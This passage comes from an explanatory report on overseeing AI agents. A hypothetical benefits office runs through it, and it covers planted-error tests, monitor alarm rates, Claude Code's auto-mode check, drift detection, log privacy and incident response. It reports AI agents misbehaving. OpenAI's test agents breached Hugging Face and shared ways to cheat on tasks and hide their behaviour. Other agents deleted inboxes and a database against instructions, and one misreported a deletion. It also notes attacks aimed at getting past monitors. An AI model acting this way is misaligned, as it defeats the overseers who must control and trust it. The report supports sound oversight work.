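A better study would randomly assign caseworkers to use the agent either a lot or very little for six months. At the start and the end, researchers would plant the same errors for both groups, some in requests for approval and some in work the caseworkers were only watching. If the heavy users stepped in less often but caught at least as many serious errors, that would support Anthropic's reading. If they caught fewer, the researchers should test them again after a week away from the agent. A full recovery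 would point to fatigue, which the office can manage with shorter sessions. A lasting decline would support Mitchell and colleagues, and make it more important for caseworkers to keep deciding a few cases a month without the agent.

### Deciding beforehand when to step in

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people should do more of the oversight before the agent acts. Intervening in each action removes the benefit of using an agent, and reviewing patterns of behaviour afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose that the principal write a "normative agenda" covering the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations that matter when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case to a person. The principal then repeatedly inspects what the agent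 has done and revises the agenda.

One example is an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. Each decision to decline a meeting is reasonable on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, the agent mostly turns away students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The professor cares about supervising students but never wrote that down, and discovers the omission only by looking at the whole week.

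The benefits office has the same problem with its queue. Its agenda could state that people with incomplete papers must not lose their claims because of delays, and that software must send any application that reaches its 40th day to a caseworker. The purpose would also guide the agent in cases the rule doesn't cover.

This approach depends on somebody foreseeing enough. The 40-day rule exists only if someone at the office has thought about what the 60-day rule will do. Baum and colleagues call an incomplete or unsuitable agenda a "specification failure" and rely on repeated inspection to correct it. Inspection works well for the queue, where the office has weeks to notice a problem, but poorly for a letter that tells an employer about a claim, because the office would learn what the agenda lacked from the harm itself. Those letters still need approval one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission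 Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites the opposite difficulty, that a sensible permission given in advance may not suit a later situation.

An agent told to hand over unfamiliar cases would have to judge which cases are unfamiliar, just as it must judge which actions are serious enough to ask about. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop to ask at the right moments.

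Baum and colleagues accept that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if nobody acts on them. They also say an institution should postpone using a high-risk agent if it can't make the agent follow an agenda or can't inspect it properly. Their account assumes that the principal is one person, and they say it needs more work before it fits an institution. The benefits office would at least have to specify who may revise the agenda and how caseworkers and applicants can object to it.

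### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An auditor could confirm that the office has trained its caseworkers, warned them about automation bias and given them a stop button, even if those caseworkers catch only one error in seven. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such checklists with tests of whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them. Such tests are more convincing, but they need expertise and time, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another.

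The office can test its review process during normal work by planting known errors among the requests for approval. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries". Examples include a refusal based on the wrong person's wages or a payment with a misplaced decimal point. Twenty a month, at three minutes each, would take one hour to review. The cases should be fictitious, and the software must not send any planted letter, even if a caseworker approves it. Caseworkers should know that the office plants errors, but not when.

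If the caseworkers catch 16 of the 20 errors in a month, their estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Catching 48 of 60 over three months would narrow that range to 68–88%. Twenty errors a month are therefore enough to assess the caseworkers as a group but far too few to rank individuals.

The catch rate also lets the office estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch a share c of errors and stop k real ones in a month, the total number of real errors is about k/c, and the number they missed is about

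k(1 − c)/c

Suppose caseworkers stop four real errors. They probably missed one more if their catch rate is 80%, or six more if it is 40%. Without planted errors, the office couldn't tell which, because it would see four stopped letters in either case.

This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Obvious planted errors would overstate how many real errors caseworkers catch, so the office should copy errors from its own past cases, including subtle ones such as a summary that omits the applicant's explanation. Planting also raises the share of wrong requests from 1% to about 3%, which may keep caseworkers more alert, so the measured rate may not hold if the planting stops. The office should also count how often caseworkers reject correct letters, since a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every planted error but delay 990 valid actions.

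The same method can compare ways of presenting a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions by time and the other linked them to their combined consequences. The office could run this comparison with a wage request that looks harmless until the caseworker sees that the agent has already written to the same employer twice.

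Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Caseworkers who fear this may reject too much or warn each other about planted cases. The office can reduce the risk by reporting results for groups and by using missed errors to decide on breaks, rotation or training.

Before choosing a remedy, the institution should find out why reviewers missed the errors. The grading study by Faas and colleagues cites four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the problem, the ability to concentrate, and the motivation to do the job properly. More training won't help a caseworker who noticed the wages were wrong but had a target of 40 approvals before lunch.

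## Monitoring the system's behaviour automatically

The benefits office's caseworkers see the 1,000 actions a month that need approval, and a supervisor samples 300 of the rest. A monitor, which is software that examines an agent's actions or records and flags some of them for attention, can check all 100,000. It doesn't get bored, but it makes mistakes, and a person still has to decide what each alarm means. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody yet understands their limits well.

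### From an action to a correction

Suppose the agent adds a note about unpaid rent to an applicant's file, but the note is about someone else with the same name. The agent is allowed to add notes without asking, so no caseworker sees this one before it goes in the file.

Software outside the agent should log the action, with the time, the case number, the tool, the text of the note, the configuration in use and the reply from the records system. The reply matters because an attempted change can fail. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, and its own account of its work is no substitute for it. Shapira and colleagues found that an agent said it had deleted an email that was still in the mailbox.

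The monitor then reads the entry. It may apply a fixed rule, such as comparing the date of birth in the source document with the one in the file, or it may use a language model to judge whether the note makes sense. Rules are predictable and take little computing power, but they catch only the problems that somebody thought of. A language model can catch others, though its mistakes are harder to predict.

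If the dates don't match, the monitor raises an alarm, which has to reach a named person. That person needs to see the document, the note and the file side by side to judge whether the alarm is correct. If it is, they restore the earlier version of the file and find out whether a caseworker has already relied on the note. A confirmed alarm may also be a reason to restrict the agent, but the repair shouldn't wait for that decision.

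The office also has to choose when the monitor runs. If it runs before the system acts, it can block a mistake, which makes it a control in Manheim and Homewood's terms, but if it runs afterwards, it can only help someone repair the damage. A nightly check is probably soon enough for a note in a file, but it's too late for a letter already sent to an employer.

### What to monitor

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey divides monitoring into six categories. The table adds examples of what the benefits office could measure in each.

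| Category | What it covers | Example from the benefits office | A difficulty that the survey records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Errors in a fixed weekly sample of summaries | Reliable correct answers are scarce |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Hours when the agent is down, and actions missing from the log | Logs lie scattered across several systems |
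| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Time caseworkers spend on each approval | Mostly unhappy people answer surveys |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Instructions hidden in applicants' documents | A system may behave differently when it detects a monitor |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Wage requests sent without permission | Policies change and differ between places |
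| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Claims closed under the 60-day rule, by type of applicant | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in each case |

In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops for federal officials, outside experts and members of its AI consortium. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers into categories and challenges. The survey reports over 250 participants, although its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. It covers what practitioners find difficult but doesn't test which methods work. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before the large studies of agents from 2026.

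The lack of trusted standards is the gap that affects the office most. Participants often didn't know what to measure, which tools anyone had assessed, or what to do when they found an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also found that which measures are useful depends heavily on the setting, so the office can't rely on a monitor built for programming agents to detect an unfair summary. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

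Some participants raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If the director asks for fewer alarms, for example, the easiest way to comply is to make the monitor less sensitive.

### Who can see what

Even a good monitor can examine only the records it receives, and no organisation has all the relevant records. When customers build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic can analyse individual tool calls but has no reliable way to link them into a session. It can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through, or whether someone reviewed the output later. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, which is its own product.

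A provider with the same view of the benefits office might see one call that opens a medical report and another that drafts a letter, without knowing that both concern the same applicant. Anthropic also leaves out groups of similar actions that involve too few calls or customers. This protects privacy, but a new kind of unplanned behaviour is likely to be rare at first, so such an analysis would omit it.

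The office can see the whole workflow only if it combines the logs from its email, case files and payment system. It knows much less about the model. A participant in the NIST workshops described how hard it is to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and make sure someone can monitor each new feature. The office could at least record the model version with every action, so it can compare results before and after an update.

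Neither organisation sees the final effect. The log shows that a refusal letter went out on Tuesday, but not that the applicant borrowed money on Friday. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the information held by the companies that host models, the companies that build applications, the users and the people affected. The paper came out before agents were common, but the division still fits. To learn about effects, the office has to connect its logs to complaints, appeals and telephone calls with applicants. Recording the case number with each complaint would let staff find what the agent did.

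The office's logs also won't cover any AI system that the office doesn't know about. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned employees who had access to approved AI tools but used personal accounts for some questions. If a caseworker pastes an applicant's letter into a chatbot through a personal account, the office will have no record of it.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of the agent's 100,000 monthly actions exceed its authority, the highest number consistent with the provider's 3,000 clean trials. The monitor catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions.

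It therefore catches 90 violations. But 1% of the other 99,900 actions is 999, so the office receives 1,089 alarms, and the share that are real is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%

About 11 of every 12 alarms are false, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmless actions. Harmless actions are so much more common than violations that a 1% error rate on them produces more alarms than all the violations do. At three minutes each, reviewing the alarms would take about 54 hours a month, slightly more than the office spends on approvals.

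In general, if a share p of actions are violations, the monitor catches a share c of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

When p is small, reducing f increases the share of alarms that are real far more than raising c does. If the monitor caught 99% of violations instead of 90%, that share would rise only from 8.3% to 9%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1%, the share would rise to 47%. The share also falls as the agent improves. If violations fell from 100 to 10 a month and the monitor stayed the same, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real, and the staff who check them would have good reason to expect the next one to be false.

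One remedy is a second, more careful check of whatever the first one flags. Anthropic does this in auto mode, the feature of Claude Code that approves actions automatically. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a language model reasons about the same material before deciding. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real work, and both stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. However, on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

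If the same rates applied to the benefits office, the filter alone would raise about 8,600 alarms a month, 1% of them real, and miss about seven violations. Both stages together would raise about 480 alarms, 17% of them real, and miss 17 violations. For notes and drafts, having far fewer false alarms seems worth the extra missed violations. For wage requests and refusals, the office would do better to keep the more sensitive setting, since there are only 1,000 of them and a caseworker reads each one anyway.

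The rates come from programming, and 52 cases is a small sample. Given random variation alone, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### Auditing what the monitor missed

The original monitor, which catches 90% of violations, leaves 98,911 actions unflagged, and 10 of them are violations. A supervisor who audits a random 1,000 of these actions should expect to find 0.1 violations. The probability of finding none is about

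(1 − 1,000/98,911)¹⁰ ≈ 90%

To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the supervisor would have to check about 25,600 actions, which would take nearly 1,300 hours at three minutes each.

An audit that finds no violations is weak evidence that the monitor works. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 actions is compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.3%, or almost 300 violations among the unflagged actions. If the monitor had caught 90 violations and missed 300, its catch rate would be 23%, but the supervisor couldn't distinguish it from a monitor that catches 90%.

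Targeted audits cover actions where violations are more likely. For the benefits office, these could be actions on files of applicants who share a name, actions in the week after a configuration change, and actions that the monitor almost flagged. Suppose these make up 2,000 of the unflagged actions and include eight of the 10 missed violations. Auditing a random 1,000 of them would take the same amount of work as auditing a random 1,000 of all unflagged actions, but it would find about four violations, with less than a 1% chance of finding none.

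But this result doesn't show how common violations are elsewhere, and the office chooses targets based on what it already suspects. The other 96,911 actions could contain a new kind of fault. The supervisor should therefore keep the monthly random sample of 300, which is still useful for finding common problems, and spend the remaining time on targeted checks.

To measure the catch rate, the office can plant violations in a copy of the log, as it plants errors among its caseworkers' approval requests. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted violations, its true catch rate for those kinds of violation is probably between 83% and 94%. The test takes little work because software does the checking. As with caseworkers, it overstates the catch rate if the planted violations are easier to recognise than real ones.

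None of these methods would find the problem with the queue, because each of the agent's actions is within its authority. The office has to monitor results as well as actions, for example by counting the applications that reach their 40th day. Skumanich and Kim describe a similar case, in which a writing assistant's outputs look appropriate to every team that uses it but repeat the same narrative structures across unrelated tasks. In the benefits office, a count of repeated phrases might show that the agent had described hundreds of applicants as "uncooperative" in nearly identical words. Someone would still have to read the files to learn whether the description was fair.

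### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour or results after it enters use. It can happen because the provider updates the model, applicants start to send different documents, or the agent's old notes begin to affect its work. An alarm for each bad action doesn't show whether bad actions are becoming more common.

Suppose reviewers check the same number of summaries against the original documents every week and normally find five errors. One approach is to raise an alarm when the weekly count is far outside its usual range. If errors occur independently at a constant rate, a count with a mean of five has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. A limit three standard deviations above the mean is then 5 + 3 × 2.24 ≈ 11.7 errors.

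That limit is good at detecting a sudden jump, but it ignores what happened in earlier weeks. A cumulative sum keeps track of them:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, m is the normal number, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of good weeks doesn't hide a later deterioration. The office raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. With m = 5, k = 2.5 and h = 10, five weeks might look like this:

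| Week | Errors | Errors − 5 − 2.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 11 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.5 | 11.0 |

The alarm comes in week five, although no weekly count exceeds 11.7. A supervisor looking at these five counts would probably notice the increase without a formula. The formula is more useful if the office tracks five kinds of error in each of its ten branches, since nobody will study 50 series of numbers every week.

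Choosing the threshold h again means balancing missed problems against false alarms. With h = 5, the alarm would have come in week four. If the true rate stayed at five errors a week, h = 10 would produce a false alarm at most once every 3,000 weeks on average, or about once every 60 weeks across 50 series. With h = 5, those 50 series could produce as many as three false alarms a month.

The allowance k determines how large a change the office can detect. A value of 2.5 is half the difference between five and 10 errors, so it suits detecting a doubling. If errors rose to seven a week and stayed there, the sum would tend to fall back towards zero, and the alarm might take many months. A second sum with a smaller k would detect that change sooner, but it would also need a higher threshold. The office shouldn't recalculate m from recent weeks, because it would then treat a slow deterioration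 as normal.

All of this depends on counting errors correctly. Rao and colleagues identify the lack of reliable correct answers as one of the main barriers to monitoring, because such answers often arrive late or cost a lot to obtain. The office may learn that a refusal was wrong only when the applicant wins an appeal months later. Until then it relies on reviewers, and if they tire and overlook more errors, the agent will appear to improve. The office can detect this change in the reviewers by checking whether they catch fewer of the planted errors.

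To find the cause of an alarm, the office could rerun the agent on the few hundred cases it set aside before it began using the agent. If the agent does worse on them than it used to, the configuration has probably changed. If it does as well as before, the office should look at the new applications and at how its reviewers count errors.

### Letting software approve actions

A monitor that checks actions before they run can replace the person who approves them. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans for Claude Code. In this mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review and reverse the edits. Most other actions go through the two-stage check. If the check blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a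 session, the software asks the user.

The check receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude can't argue its way past the check, and removes the tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. The drawback is that if the user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude names a particular one, the check can't determine whether Claude looked up the name or made it up.

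Anthropic reports two miss rates on its page about the new default, last updated in October. The first comes from the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of them and missed 11%. Testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped six that auto mode would have allowed. The second rate comes from attacks that Apollo Research devised to find weaknesses in the check, and it fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Anthropic says the 7% doesn't represent ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

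For a benefits office, the 17% from March may be more relevant than either figure, though it is older. It measured cases in which Claude went too far while trying to help, and writing to a landlord is more like those cases than like an attack. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked Claude to tidy up some proposed changes, the check treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. A caseworker who writes "sort this one out" would create the same problem.

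Anthropic also compared actual sessions from May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, so they don't give the rate in ordinary sessions. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

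The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested such attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, using 72 scenarios run ten times each, and none succeeded. If only the scenarios count as independent trials, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, as the benefits office does with its restricted email program.

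Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable result from an independent test with 128 ambiguous scenarios in software operations. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Many risky changes never reached the check because the agent made them by editing files, which auto mode allows. The test deliberately used unclear permissions and predates Anthropic's August figures, so it doesn't contradict the 11%. But it shows that a monitor's miss rate can be much lower for the actions it examines than for everything the agent does.

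Miss rates can also rise as models change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The benefits office could let software release its 1,000 hard-to-undo actions each month, but the software's 17% miss rate was measured on programming tasks and may not hold for benefits decisions. If it did hold and 10 of the actions were wrong, the software would let through about two, as many as caseworkers who catch 80% of errors and fewer than caseworkers who catch 40%. A check given only instructions and proposed actions can detect a letter to the wrong address but not a refusal that ignores the applicant's evidence. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

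Using both would be better. If the software missed 17% of errors and caseworkers missed 20%, independently of each other, about four wrong actions a year would get through, compared with 24 when the caseworkers work alone. But the errors the software misses may also be harder for caseworkers to spot, and caseworkers may read less carefully if they know software has already checked a letter. The office can check for this by comparing caseworkers' catch rate on planted errors before and after it introduces the software. NIST's *New Report*, a short summary of the survey, lists the balance between automated and human checks as an open question.

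### Privacy in the logs

A complete log of the agent's work would contain the medical reports, wages and rent arrears of 5,000 applicants a month. It would be a second copy of the office's most sensitive records, and whoever runs the monitor could read it. It would also show how many seconds each caseworker spent on each approval. An office that records much less may be unable to tell whether a letter revealed a diagnosis. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't explain a refusal to an applicant who appeals in the third month.

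Removing names doesn't resolve this conflict. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user, even if the identifier itself reveals nothing. In a small town, "wage request to the bakery, Tuesday, 10:14" might identify an applicant.

Skumanich and Kim propose monitoring totals and patterns instead of tracking individuals. Software aggregates interactions over a period, compares the results with a baseline and passes anything unusual to human reviewers, who document their decisions. The system keeps no user profiles and need not store the raw content. This would be enough to detect a growing number of applications at the bottom of the queue. But if the agent had put notes in the wrong files, the office would know that something had gone wrong without knowing which applicants to contact.

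The office could instead log some actions in more detail than others. For all 100,000 actions, it would log the time, case number, tool, configuration and result. It would keep the full content only for the 1,000 hard-to-undo actions and the roughly 1,100 alarms, about 2% of the total. For everything else, the log would point to the version of the file that the agent read or changed, so that an auditor with a reason could open it in the case system under the usual access rules. This works only if the case system keeps old versions. Any draft the agent discarded would be lost, along with any evidence of what it had nearly sent.

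The office has to make a similar decision about staff data. Group results are enough to detect fatigue or a confusing screen, but the office also has to be able to identify a caseworker who uses the agent to look up a neighbour. It could store names separately from the rest of the log and require two people to agree before anyone matches names to entries. That would delay an urgent investigation, though probably by hours rather than days. If staff feel watched whenever they use the official agent, some may switch to personal accounts that the office can't monitor.

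Applicants may also change what they write if they learn that software examines every message. One might leave out an illness that would have supported the claim. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom, and a benefits office is part of the government. The office should tell applicants what it records, who can read it and when it deletes it. It should settle these rules before the agent starts work, because it can't recover details it never logged, and managers may be reluctant to give up a detailed log once they have started using it for other purposes.

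## Responding when the system does something unplanned

An applicant phones the benefits office to ask why she has only ten days to send her bank statements. No such deadline exists. The office's AI agent, which is allowed to send standard document requests without approval, has begun adding a ten-day deadline to about 100 of the 4,000 requests it sends each month. Some applicants will give up because they think they are too late.

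Customers of Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, had a similar experience. Its AI support agent, which signed its replies "Sam", explained a login fault by citing a policy that didn't exist. Wang and colleagues recount that customers took this for the company's official position, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

The office needs a procedure for unplanned behaviour. Staff notice the behaviour, decide whether it is harmful, stop or restrict the system, preserve the records, undo what they can, tell the people affected, investigate, change the configuration and share what they learned. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a shorter list in much the same order, from detection and triage to external reporting. Staff stop or restrict the system before investigating because the agent would otherwise go on sending letters while they look for the cause. They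 preserve records before undoing anything because a repair can destroy evidence.

### What 695 recorded failures have in common

How much of this procedure an office can carry out depends on choices it made before anything went wrong, which is the main conclusion of the taxonomy Wang and colleagues published in 2026. They started with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections of reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. They found 979 by searching for known agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing 29 duplicates, they checked the rest against news reports and dropped 255 in which there was no real agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure hadn't arisen between an agent and people. That left 695 incidents.

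Two of the researchers described what went wrong in 200 of these incidents and grouped the descriptions. The team revised the groups over more than 16 rounds and ended up with 12 kinds of failure. They also recorded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions, and high if the agent led the work while a person delegated, approved or watched.

| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
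|---|---|---|---|
| People don't know that it is an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| People can't easily pause or limit it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| It does more than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
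| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can properly repair the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Its behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| It carries old permissions into new activities | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| People come to depend on it unhealthily | 54 | 49 | 5 |

The rows add up to more than 695 because one incident can involve several failures. Agents with low autonomy were involved in 453 incidents, partly because Wang and colleagues count chatbots and voice assistants as agents. Every kind of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, so giving the benefits office's agent less autonomy would probably change how it fails without preventing failure altogether.

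Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the system is configured, not only on the model. In one of their cases, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report what it found, he would have received a list. The conclusion is convincing for single cases like this one, but the incident counts support it less strongly because nobody ran the same model in two configurations. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so they involve newer systems as well as more autonomy.

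The collection does not even include every relevant incident in the two databases. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that their searches did not return and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that about 230 are missing. None of the 23 needed a new category, but by the rule of three, up to 13% of the missing incidents still might.

### Noticing, and what delay costs

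A hundred false deadlines a month is about 3.3 a day. If the office discovers the fault after 14 days, about 47 applicants have received a false deadline. If it discovers the fault after one day, about three have. If phoning each applicant, sending a correction and checking the file takes an hour, one person would need more than a week to help 47 applicants and a morning to help three.

The delay in finding a fault depends on how often staff check the letters. If they check all of them every 28 days and a fault can begin at any time, it will run for 14 days on average before they find it. Checking every two days reduces the average to one day. The supervisor's monthly sample of 300 actions is much less useful here because it has only a 26% chance of including any of the 100 letters.

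The monitor from the previous section would flag about three violations on the first day, along with about 33 harmless actions. Reviewing these alarms takes less than two hours. If they go unreviewed for a fortnight because nobody has time, the office still ends up with the 47 cases, even though the monitor worked.

The institution also has to act on what its employees notice. A caseworker who takes the applicant's call might apologise and tell her to ignore the deadline, which solves the problem for her but not for other applicants. The institution therefore needs a single place where every employee can report odd behaviour, and the person who reads the reports needs the authority to restrict the agent.

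### Early warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what can happen when a warning reaches the wrong people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which was allowed. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the messages or understand their importance. Staff repaired the service, and testing resumed.

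The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it, OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not yet know that it was responsible. OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. Security Affairs, relaying a Reuters report, also writes that OpenAI realised the agent was its own only after the announcement, and adds that the companies first spoke around 20 July.

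OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role in the breach on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). On 28 July, an executive at the cloud company Modal Labs disclosed that agents had also hacked one of its customers (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one the same day.

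OpenAI now has software that pages researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, but that isn't yet in place. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight.

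Under the 30-minute rule, people have to justify letting the system continue, instead of justifying a decision to stop it. The benefits office couldn't apply this rule to every alarm, because 11 out of 12 are false, so the agent would be off much of the time. It could apply the rule to a short list of events, such as a letter sent to the wrong person or a payment changed without approval. Even then, an agent working only in office hours would take about 300 actions in half an hour.

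OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules address the May failure more directly than faster alerts, which wouldn't have solved the problem because a team had already seen the behaviour.

### Deciding whether the behaviour is harmful

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a mostly defunct German wiki, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide their behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident but saw the wiki case as more like a research finding. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after Reuters revealed it.

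The label can determine who hears about a problem and how soon, so the office should base it on who could be affected, regardless of which team finds the behaviour. Staff can ask whether the behaviour has reached anyone outside the office, whether it is still happening, whether they can undo it, and whether the same problem could be in other files. The false deadline is clearly an incident. So is a blocked attempt to email a landlord, because the email could have caused harm if the block had failed.

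Some surprises are harmless or useful. In the first section's example, the agent began adding notes to incomplete applications saying that the form still asked for an obsolete certificate. This is no reason to stop the agent, but someone should record the change, read a sample of the notes and consider whom they might disadvantage. If a sample of 50 notes contains nothing that would prejudice a caseworker against an applicant, up to 6% of all such notes could still do so.

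The office then has to decide whether to forbid the notes, allow them within limits (for instance, only about the form and never about the applicant), or keep collecting examples until a set date. If it allows them, it should add them to what the agent is authorised to do, include them in its tests and adjust the monitor. Leaving a useful habit unofficial is risky because a model update could end it without anyone noticing, after staff have come to rely on it. The agent might also go from commenting on the form to commenting on the applicant's honesty, because nobody would have set a limit against that.

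### Stopping or narrowing the system

In February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting the Gmail inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She repeatedly told it to stop, but "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

A stop command typed to an agent works only if the agent processes and follows it. The office needs a stop that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a switch that disables its account in the email program and the case system. Staff should test the switch while the agent is in the middle of a batch of work, and count how many actions still go through. Actions the agent has already started may continue after it is stopped. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecoms company whose software kept sending out technicians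 by mistake while staff tried to halt it, and each failed attempt left more technicians on the road.

Sometimes an AI system acts too quickly for any stop to work, and only a limit set beforehand helps. At the company PocketOS, for example, a coding agent deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Shutting down the whole agent because of the false deadlines would also hurt applicants, since staff would have 20,000 more drafts a month to write. A narrower remedy is to withdraw the agent's permission to send requests for documents. It could still draft them, and caseworkers would check and send them. At three minutes each, 4,000 requests take 200 hours a month, or a little under an hour per branch each working day. The office can manage that for a few weeks. A full stop makes sense if nobody can tell which other letters or files the fault has affected.

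Many products can only be fully on or fully off. When a design feature in Figma kept producing close copies of Apple's weather app, the company disabled it for everyone. An office that wants to withdraw permissions one at a time should check that the system allows this before buying it.

### Preserving records and undoing the damage

Somebody should copy the evidence before anyone corrects a file or restarts the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping three kinds. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and its surrounding software, including any written reasoning. System documentation identifies the exact version and any recent changes. Tool records show what access the agent had, how it got that access, the tool's state before and after, and any errors.

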